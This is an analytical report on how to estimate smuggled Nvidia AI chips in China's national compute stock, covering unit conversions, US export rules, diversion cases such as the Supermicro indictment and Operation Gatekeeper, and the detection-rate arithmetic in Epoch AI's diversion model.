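# Counting smuggled AI chips in China's national compute stock

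## What a national count of AI chips includes

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Most of the world's AI computing power comes from chips designed by the American company Nvidia, which usually reach buyers inside servers, often eight to a server. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable chips to China, citing their possible military uses. Many have reached China anyway through intermediaries, third countries and shell companies (firms with little business of their own that stand in for the real buyer). No seller or customs office reports these chips as going to China, so anyone totalling China's computing power has to estimate them.

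If a distributor sells a server to a firm in Malaysia and the firm then ships it to Shenzhen, the distributor's records still show a Malaysian sale. A researcher working from sales figures will therefore count the server in Malaysia. Trade statistics sometimes contain signs of such shipments. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

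### The supply-side sum

The usual way to count is to add up supply. China's national compute stock, meaning all the AI chips physically inside the country on a given date, is then:

**China's stock = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips**

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, considers legal imports, domestic production, and smuggled chips separately. It measures them in H100-equivalents (H100e), which rate each chip by its arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Legal imports come to a little over 460,000 H100e. This is the firmest figure because the sellers are public companies whose filings show roughly what they sold to China. Domestic production comes to about 904,000 H100e, more than three quarters of it from Huawei, though it's an open question whether the Chinese chips perform as well as their specifications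 indicate. There are no filings for smuggled chips, and published central estimates range from about 450,000 to 660,000 H100e.

Strictly, the sum should also subtract chips that have stopped working, but ChinaTalk leaves this out. The omission probably matters little so far, because Epoch AI estimates that a typical chip lasts three to six years, and the oldest legal imports, the A100s that China bought before October 2022, amount to only about 62,000 H100e.

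Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad, which is known as remote access. ChinaTalk estimates these at roughly a million H100e and includes them in its headline total of 2.8 million, so that total is larger than a national stock as defined here. Rented chips are better counted separately because a chip in the Malaysian state of Johor is already part of Malaysia's stock, whoever is using it. The renter can also lose access to it when a contract ends or the rules change, as the US rules on remote access did in November 2026. And as of early 2026 US export controls generally allowed such rentals, so the chips were not smuggled. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate dataset for the computing power that AI developers use, as distinct from what they own.

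Ownership and location don't match perfectly either. In its ownership data, Epoch AI defines "China" as companies based in mainland China, wherever their machines are, though it thinks most of those machines are probably on the mainland. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which launched the dataset, put China at just over 5% of world computing power at the end of 2025. That figure excluded smuggled and rented chips.

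### Counting each chip once

Every smuggled chip is already counted elsewhere, because Nvidia sold it to a declared buyer in a declared country. An analyst who adds the chip to China's total has to subtract it from that buyer's, or it will be counted twice in the world total. The subtraction doesn't change China's own stock, but it affects China's share of the world total and any comparison with Malaysia or Singapore.

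The hard part is knowing whose total to subtract the smuggled chips from. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's chips among the big American cloud companies, a few other named owners, China, and a remainder called "Other" that holds roughly a quarter of the total. It assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from the biggest customers' allocations, since most seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia, so it subtracts them from "Other". This seems reasonable, but it doesn't show which country's stock was too high.

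Such errors happen even when both entries are in the same spreadsheet. According to Epoch AI's changelog (2026), the group discovered in April 2026 that it had not been properly subtracting Oracle's chips from "Other". The mistake had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or 5%, which is more than either central estimate of the total smuggled into China.

Sales-based counts also have a timing problem. Chip companies book a sale when they deliver to their first customer, and Epoch AI points out that that customer can be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. Weeks or months may pass before the chips are used, so a count for 31 December includes chips that were still in a factory or on a ship.

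### Diverted chips and smuggled chips

A diverted chip is one that left its authorised sales channel for an undeclared buyer or destination. A smuggled chip is a restricted chip that physically reached China without the required US licence. People often use the words interchangeably, which causes counting errors.

Suppose that 10,000 chips ordered by a Malaysian buyer are diverted to undeclared destinations, and 7,000 of them reach China. Customs officers may have seized some of the other 3,000. Others may be in a warehouse, or running in a third country for a customer who kept their name off the paperwork. A correct count subtracts 10,000 chips from the Malaysian buyer's total, adds 7,000 to China's, and accounts for the remaining 3,000 separately. Counting all 10,000 as smuggled into China would overstate the number that arrived there by 43%.

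Prosecutors and journalists outside China mostly see chips leaving, so they usually report the 10,000 that left. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which models smuggling through the end of 2025, therefore allows for uncertainty in each case about whether the missing chips reached China.

### Chips, H100e, dollars and gigawatts

Court papers tend to report the dollar value of chips, data-centre operators report power, and company announcements report the number of chips. A batch of 1,000 B200s, the Nvidia flagship chip that started shipping in late 2024, shows how these units relate.

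Epoch AI calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. The ratio for a B200 is about 2.5, so the batch of 1,000 counts as 2,500 H100e. The B200 price reports and assumptions that Epoch AI collects range from about $30,000 to $42,000 per chip, or $30 million to $42 million for the batch. Epoch AI allows 2,080 watts per B200, including its share of the surrounding computer equipment, so the batch needs 2.1 megawatts, or about 0.002 gigawatts, before cooling and other losses in the building. Gigawatts are more useful for national totals. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the world's roughly 15 million H100e needed over 10 gigawatts.

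None of these conversions can be safely reversed without knowing the chip. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, is rated at only 0.15 H100e, so it would take almost 17,000 of them to equal the 1,000 B200s. But the H20 has unusually fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than the H100 at inference, the work of running a finished model. H100e badly understates its usefulness for that purpose. Measuring in megawatts has a similar problem, since a megawatt of B200s provides nearly 1.8 times as much computing power as a megawatt of H100s.

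Dollar figures are the most likely to mislead, because the price depends on who is selling. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites an official price to Chinese buyers of about $27,000 for the H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory. Prices are far higher on the gray market, the open trade inside China in chips that US law bars from export there. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by the end of October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server was on offer for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), or over $110,000 per chip. A billion dollars buys about 37,000 H200s at the official price and fewer than 9,000 at the gray-market price.

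Sources also count chips in different units. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) described a planned shipment of 5,000 to 10,000 "modules" of eight chips each, or 40,000 to 80,000 chips. Nvidia's chief executive at the time announced 6 million Blackwell GPUs (the B200's generation), but Epoch AI explains that he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the comparable number is 3 million.

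### What the ranges mean

Nearly every figure in this field comes with a 90% interval, a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Estimators usually get it from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they draw each uncertain input at random many times to see how much the result varies.

In a made-up case, prosecutors allege that a ring diverted $1 billion of B200s. The price per chip was between $30,000 and $42,000, and between 50% and 90% of the chips reached China. A computer picks a price and an arrival share at random from these ranges. A draw of $35,000 and 70% gives 20,000 smuggled chips, while a draw of $42,000 and 50% gives about 12,000. After many thousands of draws (ChinaTalk used 200,000), the middle result, or median, is about 19,000 chips. Cutting off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results leaves a 90% interval of roughly 14,000 to 26,000.

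The simulation adds no evidence. If only 20% of the chips had arrived, running more draws would not reveal it, because the analyst's assumptions exclude 20%. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, tells readers to treat its own smuggling model as a distribution of possible outcomes, not a sum of confirmed cases (CNAS 2025).

Intervals also don't add up the way central estimates do. ChinaTalk gives 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for legal imports and 560,000 to 1.1 million for domestic production. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 90% interval for their total is narrower than the 955,000 to 1.67 million found by adding the ends, because both estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction for the total to land near either end. If the same mistake affects both estimates, for example in how the analyst converts chips to H100e, the interval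 may not be much narrower.

### Which chips count as smuggled, and when

Whether a chip in China counts as smuggled depends on the rules in force when it was exported. The table lists the main rule changes and the legal imports of Nvidia chips in each period. The import figures through April 2025 come from ChinaTalk, which relied largely on Epoch AI's data.

| Date | Change in US rules | Legal imports before the next change |
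|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | No general control on AI chips | About 198,000 A100s (62,000 H100e) |
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for chips above set levels of arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, including the A100 | About 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s (155,000 H100e together) |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits, which also catch the A800 and H800 | About 1.5 million H20s (224,000 H100e) |
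| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 and AMD's MI308 | Official H20 sales stop |
| July 2025 | Reversal of the April restriction | About $60 million of H20s |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and AMD's MI325X | See below |

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 in response to the first rule. They had slower network connections than the A100 and H100 but about the same arithmetic speed, so for a year China could legally buy chips that each count as a full H100e.

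When the US government restricted H20 exports to China in April 2025, Nvidia said the government was worried that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). By July the government had decided to allow shipments to resume, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the chip, and Lianhe Zaobao's *英伟达披露过去一个季度向中国出售少量H200晶片* puts Nvidia's H20 revenue after the US reversal at only about $60 million.

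Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions of the H200 rule: independent testing in the United States, checks on buyers, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume that goes to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

A chip's model name no longer shows whether it was smuggled. An H200 that reached China in 2024 was smuggled, but one that arrived in September 2026 could be a licensed import or could have come by the indirect routes that, according to CNA, small quantities still take. A photograph of an H200 in a Chinese server hall was fairly good evidence of smuggling in 2025 but is much weaker evidence now.

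### Licences approved and chips delivered

The largest figures cited for legal H200 sales come from export licensing. In November 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published data on licence applications from December 2025 through May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, according to Mathur in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The committee's records mark the approved orders as "not shipped".

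Deliveries of H200 chips to China started late and stayed small. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had arrived by May, and that in July a Commerce official described shipments as very few. Nvidia disclosed that H200 sales to China made up under 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, an amount that etnet's *【ＡＩ】英偉達確認向華交付H200芯片，惟銷售收入佔數據中心業務不足1%* (2026) puts at less than $890 million.

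In the quarter to 25 October 2026, the latest with a figure, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, and then stopped shipping them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips, a tenth of the number approved. The conversion is rough because, as Financial Express notes, Nvidia did not say how much of the money came from the H200. The previous quarter adds at most another 33,000 chips.

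About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report carried by CNA. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so including this stockpile in China's total would more than double the legal-imports line. The stockpile is also several times larger than Nvidia's reported sales can account for, perhaps because most of the chips still belong to Nvidia or its distributors, who have not booked them as sold. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. A count of H200s that had legally entered mainland China by November 2026 should therefore probably be in the tens of thousands, and at most not much above 120,000.

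## How restricted servers leave the recorded supply chain

A licensed sale can be traced through records to the Chinese buyer. Much of the information in a smuggled server's records is also accurate, but those records end in a country other than China.

Nvidia sells most of its chips through partners. Server makers such as Lenovo and Supermicro build the chips into servers, which they sell directly or through distributors. The declared buyer, the company named on the order form, has to state who will use the servers. In a diversion case, the declared buyer passes them to brokers, who deliver them to someone other than the stated user. Each company in this chain keeps records.

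| Who keeps the record | What it contains | Where it stops being reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips supplied to each partner, and a list of approved buyers | Nvidia mostly knows the final user from what partners and their customers declare |
| Server maker | Orders, invoices, serial numbers, and the buyer's statement about the user | The delivery is real, but the statement may be false |
| Distributor | What it bought and to whom it resold | As above, and its own staff may be part of the scheme |
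| Freight firms and customs offices | Packing lists, cargo receipts and export declarations | Each covers one leg of the journey, and the sender describes the goods |
| Declared buyer | Warehouse inventories and data-centre leases | The servers may already have left |
| Real user | Its own inventory | Probably accurate, but not public |

In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment cites an order for 27 servers with H100 chips, costing about $7.6 million. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as their destination. Prosecutors say an associate of the owner emailed a Malaysian official soon afterwards, saying that all 27 had gone to China. If so, the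 packing list correctly recorded the trip to Kuala Lumpur but not the final destination of the roughly 216 chips (at eight per server).

### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected to Supermicro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant. The main public source for the sums involved is the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. In it, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian firm they call "Company-1" bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro between 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The servers often went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics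 firm repack them and send them to China.

The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers Company-1 bought, not the amount smuggled. The only figure prosecutors give for servers reaching China is at least $510 million, which they allege went there between late April and mid-May 2025. They clearly believe the full amount was larger. They also say that Company-1's real servers had already gone to China by the time inspectors came to see them, but they don't say how much those were worth. The $510 million covers only servers assembled in the United States, while the $2.5 billion includes some assembled elsewhere. So $510 million is the least that prosecutors expressly allege, and $2.5 billion is roughly the most that could have reached China through this customer in those two years.

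The $510 million also can't be scaled up to cover the whole period, because the weeks it covers were probably a rush. New US export restrictions were due to start on 13 May 2025, and *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) quotes messages from the indictment in which Liaw urges a Company-1 executive to get orders shipped before that date. At the pace of those weeks, Company-1 would have gone through two years of purchases in under four months.

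Supermicro's accounts would not have helped an outsider spot any of this, because the money was real and on paper came from a fast-growing customer in Southeast Asia. According to Gerut, Company-1 bought $99.7 million of goods in the 2024 financial year, making it Supermicro's 11th-largest customer. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) puts the front company's share of Supermicro's earnings from 2024 to 2025 at one dollar in every 20.

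Secondary accounts of the case need checking against the release. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, gives $150 million for the April and May shipments, apparently by swapping two digits. According to the release, the purchases started in 2024, while The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023.

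Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's conspiracy plea doesn't establish how many servers reached China, and both dollar figures remain allegations.

Prosecutors don't explain in the release what first led the FBI and the Commerce Department to investigate. Supermicro's compliance team had become suspicious earlier, and it put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed.

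### The Taiwanese servers

The Taiwanese case provides a much better count because prosecutors tallied servers instead of dollars. In August 2026 they charged nine people over 130 Supermicro servers containing the B300, a successor to the B200. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes the checks the servers should have gone through. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's approved list, document the end user and agree not to resell. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from Nvidia and Supermicro had to visit the site.

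The declared buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, was on the list. Prosecutors allege that the defendants knew the data centre named for the servers didn't have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 of them. They also allege that an Nvidia manager in Taiwan asked the company to approve the order, claiming the checks were complete. Two Supermicro sales managers are also among the accused. If the allegations are true, some of the people Nvidia and Supermicro relied on to verify the buyer were helping it.

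The 130 diverted servers were resold in three lots of 2, 64 and 64. All 66 servers in the first two lots reached China, 50 through Indonesia and 16 directly, according to PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). From the last lot, eight reached China through Japan and Hong Kong, and the authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan. China therefore gained 74 smuggled servers, or 592 chips at eight per server. An analyst who counted all 130 servers would have added 1,040 chips, 76% too many.

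In May, Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* (2026) reported that investigators had seized 50 servers, six fewer than in the August charges. The number that went through Indonesia was also 50, so someone compiling cases from news reports could mistake the seized servers for delivered ones, or list the May and August seizures as separate events.

Supermicro seems to have helped expose the scheme. It said in its *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), a letter to customers dated 1 July, that it had been giving the Taiwanese authorities information for several months. It later said this cooperation had led to the arrests of two former employees.

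Two defendants have confessed to all charges, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). The charges against the others are still unproven. Exporting the chips to China isn't in itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors relied on other offences, mainly breach of trust and forgery. A court could therefore convict someone of lying to Supermicro without deciding exactly how many servers reached China.

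### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, which US prosecutors in Houston announced in December 2025, is the best proven of the three cases, but its dollar figures are the hardest to interpret. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, have pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, most of it in attempted exports. *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, from the Houston-area outlet Covering Katy News, reports that the company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips and paid $53 million, and that prosecutors estimate about $50 million of chips reached China.

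Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo, according to The Wire China's reconstruction of the orders from court papers. The price was about $23,000 per chip, so $50 million would buy roughly 2,200 chips, less than a third of the order. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* nevertheless says the company sold $160 million of chips to Chinese businesses.

The first purchase, in October 2024, was for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the boards went to Singapore and then Hong Kong, for a buyer in Shenzhen. Lenovo, which prosecutors have not accused of taking part, told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his paperwork. A count based on sales records would therefore place up to 480 China-bound chips in the United States. Hao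 Global was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to the US attorney quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

The second order was for 300 baseboards with 2,400 chips, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents in Atlanta stopped the first 32 boards. Covering Katy News reports that the shipment contained 32 chips, but 32 full boards would have held 256.

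Later shipments went to warehouses around New York, where workers put a made-up brand name on the chips. In May 2025 someone tipped off federal agents about pallets in New Jersey. The agents sent in an undercover officer and seized more than $30 million of equipment. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of running the relabelling and Benlin Yuan of helping to recruit people to inspect the chips. Both have pleaded not guilty.

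Prosecutors valued all the chips they seized at more than $50 million. Subtracting this from $160 million overstates how much got through, since the result of $110 million is more than double the prosecutors' own estimate. Some of the chips at the New Jersey warehouse came from a seller in Massachusetts and were never part of Hsu's order. And roughly $108 million of the order was never paid for, so most of those chips probably never left Lenovo. The US attorney was likely referring to these unpaid chips when he said that the authorities had kept about $100 million of chips from going overseas.

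Failed orders are common in other cases too. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes three people whom prosecutors accuse of trying to buy 750 servers for $170 million, and then another 500. Both deals fell through, the first because of a supplier's compliance checks. In a Florida case, prosecutors say that 400 A100s reached China but agents stopped 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. Court papers can describe all these purchases in similar language, so an analyst has to check what happened to each one.

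### What the inspectors counted

Counting servers at the declared buyer's site may not reveal diversion if replicas have taken their place. Supermicro carried out such a count in August 2025. According to Gerut, Sun told Liaw afterwards that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. If the indictment is right, those units were fakes. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had filled Company-1's storage space with non-working replicas, and that Supermicro's compliance employee was off site "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun allegedly reused some of the replicas when a Commerce Department officer inspected in December 2025.

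Counting boxes in storage shows only that objects with the right labels were there that day. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker had put serial-number labels on the replicas, so matching the labels to Supermicro's sales list would have made the false count look more reliable. In Gatekeeper, by contrast, real Nvidia chips were labeled with the name of a fake company and described in the paperwork as ordinary computer parts, so anyone searching export declarations for Nvidia products would have missed them.

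Electricity use is harder to fake. An inspector who had switched on one of the replicas would have found that it didn't work. If the 2,107 units had been eight-chip B200 servers, they would have needed about 35 megawatts by Epoch AI's power figure, more than any ordinary warehouse can supply. Prosecutors allege that Chang helped produce false leases showing enough data-centre space, which suggests that Supermicro's compliance team had asked where Company-1 would run so many machines. In Taiwan, 130 servers would have needed more than 2 megawatts, and prosecutors say that a false assurance took the place of a check there too.

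An inspection that misses diverted servers can make a count less accurate than no inspection would. An analyst might otherwise doubt a large order from a little-known company, but an apparently successful audit would give them good reason to count all the servers in Southeast Asia and none in China.

### Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong

Malaysia and Singapore appear so often because the United States, as of October 2026, didn't require a licence to ship this kind of server to either country, so the first leg can be legal and openly documented. Both have many genuine buyers, so a large order from a Malaysian firm isn't suspicious in itself. Payments can pass through the same countries. Prosecutors say that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipment companies, and Hsu's Chinese customers paid him partly through accounts in Malaysia and Singapore.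 Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was investigating Supermicro as part of an inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases. The ministry complained of limited cooperation, while Supermicro said that it had been responsive.

Diversion through Taiwan is hard to detect because the island is part of the normal supply chain. Supermicro has facilities there, and servers pass through them on the way to customers elsewhere. A server arriving in Taiwan may be staying there, waiting for delivery to another country, or, as in the B300 case, on its way to China under a Taiwanese buyer's name.

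Hong Kong is usually nearer the end of the route. US rules require a licence for Hong Kong just as they do for mainland China, so it makes a poor declared destination. Hsu's first shipment reached it through Singapore, and eight of the Taiwanese servers reached it through Japan. An analyst has to decide whether to count chips in Hong Kong as already in China. Sending an unlicensed chip there breaks US rules, but the chip may not yet have reached a mainland data centre. The analyst has to apply the same boundary to legal chips, including the H200s waiting in Hong Kong warehouses.

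Watching only these four places would miss a lot of smuggling. Most of the Taiwanese servers that arrived went through Indonesia, and investigators think the relabelled Gatekeeper chips went to Canada first. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but this ring operated inside the United States, where law enforcement is much more active. Smugglers can also change routes quickly, as Hsu did when he moved to the New York warehouses after agents stopped his shipment in Atlanta.

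### Why resale inside China is open

The secrecy largely ends once the chips are in China. The restrictions are American, and Chinese law doesn't bar a company in Shenzhen from reselling a server to another Chinese company. The Chinese government also has little reason to help enforce American restrictions. A spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, quoted by Gerut, accused the United States of abusing export controls. Beijing has discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's licensed chips, but that is different from punishing people who resell smuggled ones.

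The legal risk therefore falls mostly on people outside China. The arrests in the Supermicro, Gatekeeper and Earthmade cases all took place in the United States, and Taiwan prosecuted the B300 defendants. Sellers inside China can advertise stock and quote prices, so journalists and researchers can ask them what they have. But no public register records how many servers they sell, and two sellers may be offering the same server.

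## Estimating the total from known diversion cases

Indictments and press investigations cover only the smuggling that somebody exposed. The diversion model, one half of the estimate that Epoch AI published in April 2026, starts from those exposed cases and tries to work out how much more there was. The arithmetic is short:

**Smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate**

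The detection rate is the share of all diverted chips that investigators or journalists have uncovered. If known cases account for 100 chips in China and the detection rate is 25%, the total is 400. Epoch AI gives each input a range and runs the calculation as a Monte Carlo simulation.

### The case list

Epoch AI listed public allegations of diversion in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. It then converted each case to H100e.

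| Case | Chips | H100e | Share of total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | 39% |
| Aperia and Li Ming (two entries) | about 15,600 | about 15,600 | 6% |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 | 2% |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1% |
| Leslie Zhou | about 2,000 | about 2,000 | 1% |
| Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper) | 1,776 | 1,776 | 1% |
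| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | 1% |
| Three small cases | 466 | about 147 | under 0.1% |
| **Epoch AI's total** | **about 157,000** | **about 282,000** | |

The rows don't quite add up to the totals, probably because of rounding. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for 83% of the chips and 89% of the H100e. The other ten entries total about 28,000 H100e, and not all of them are separate cases. The Aperia and Li Ming entries, worth $250 million and $140 million, add up to the $390 million that CNAS gives for a single Singapore case.

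The quality of the evidence varies a lot from row to row. Hao Global's figure of 1,776 covers only the chips that Epoch AI believes reached China, based on the plea deal, and excludes the rest of its order. Megaspeed's figure of 50,000 is the difference between the number of chips the company imported and the number Nvidia found at its sites, and nobody has publicly shown where the missing chips went.

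Even the number of chips in a known case can be an estimate. Prosecutors valued the Supermicro servers at $2.5 billion but didn't say how many chips they contained. Epoch AI estimates 80,000 chips, or about $31,000 per chip, and assumes half were B200s. At roughly 2.5 H100e each, the 40,000 B200s equal about 101,000 H100e. The other 40,000 chips count as one H100e each, bringing the total to about 141,000 H100e.

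The assumed price per chip could be too low. The Los Angeles Times described an order in the Earthmade case for 27 H100 servers at $7.6 million, or about $35,000 per chip with the rest of the server included. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 71,000 chips, and fewer if half of them are the more expensive B200s. The mix of models matters more. If only a quarter of the 80,000 chips were B200s, rather than half, the Supermicro row would shrink by about 31,000 H100e, more than the ten smaller entries combined.

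Epoch AI says the case total could be higher or lower than the true total. Courts haven't tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may have ended up outside China, but the case total also leaves out any smuggling that never became public. Epoch AI thinks this omission is the bigger problem, and says it is "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000 H100e. Its own diversion model supports less confidence. The model's 90% interval starts at 180,000, which implies roughly a one-in-five chance that the total is below 300,000.

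### From 282,000 to 530,000

Epoch AI assumes that reporting on these cases is about 80% accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. Its median detection rate is 24.5%. A reader who applies those two medians to the case list gets:

**282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 920,000 H100e**

The published median is only about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the gap comes from discounts that Epoch AI applies to individual cases before the general 20% discount.

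For Supermicro, the estimate assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the servers went to China. The lower end is half of the upper end because the indictment says that "most of the servers" the front company ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is press reporting, the range is from zero to all 50,000 chips.

Taking the middle of each range leaves about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 56,000 for Megaspeed. With the 28,000 from the smaller cases, the list falls from 282,000 to about 190,000. Then:

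**190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 620,000 H100e**

That closes about three quarters of the gap. The rest could come from the smaller cases, which Epoch AI also discounts individually without publishing the ranges. It could also come from how Epoch AI weights the Megaspeed range. If it considers low numbers more likely than high ones, so that its median is 12,000 or 13,000 missing chips in China instead of 25,000, the estimate drops to about 530,000. A different detection rate would also close the remaining gap.

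Whatever its exact method, the model magnifies any mistake in the case list. Each 1,000 H100e on the list adds about 3,300 to the estimated total (0.8 ÷ 0.245). Raising Megaspeed's count from zero to 50,000 chips therefore raises the total from about 440,000 to 800,000 H100e, although the company's chips account for at most 111,000 of the increase. The model adds the rest, in proportion to Megaspeed's size, to account for smuggling by unknown people.

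The Supermicro range has a similar effect. Prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth of the servers in China. Counting only those servers, with everything else unchanged, would give a total of about 370,000 H100e. This reading is probably too strict, given what the indictment says about most of the servers. Still, two analysts who agree on the detection rate could reach totals hundreds of thousands of H100e apart because they read the same two cases differently.

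### The detection rate

The total depends even more on the detection rate than on the case list. The table shows the total at different detection rates, first with only the general 20% discount and then with the case-by-case discounts as well.

| Detection rate | Total with the 20% discount only | Total with case discounts as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
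| 60% | 380,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

Evidence that detection is very poor would change the estimate far more than evidence that it is very good, because the detection rate is in the denominator. With the case discounts included, lowering the rate from 25% to 10% adds about 900,000 H100e, while raising it to 80% removes only about 420,000. This is also why the published interval extends much further above the median than below it.

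Epoch AI gives two ranges for the rate. The main text of its report gives 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The model's code would show which range it uses, but Epoch AI doesn't appear to have released that code and links only to the code behind the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates.

The evidence from the numbers is mixed. Elsewhere in its smuggling model, Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The median of a lognormal is the square root of the product of the two ends of its interval. An interval of 10% to 60% gives 24.5%, which matches the median in the footnote, while 10% to 80% would give 28.3%. So the footnote seems to describe a real distribution, and the 80% looks like a slip or a leftover from another version.

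However, the published results fit the 80% version better. Dividing the discounted cases by 28.3% instead of 24.5% gives about 540,000 H100e, close to the published 530,000. If the Supermicro and Megaspeed figures are equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranges, the 80% version produces an interval of roughly 170,000 to 1.6 million, and the 60% version one of roughly 220,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's interval starts at 180,000, which is closer to the 80% version.

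The match is suggestive at best, since different case discounts could also produce it. Switching between the two versions moves the median by only about 80,000 H100e, while the interval is more than a million wide.

### Are tax evasion and corporate fraud good comparisons?

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its median estimate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these closer to chip smuggling than drug smuggling is, because of the financial fraud involved. That seems reasonable, since a smuggled server leaves behind invoices, bank transfers and a serial number, and only a few companies make such servers.

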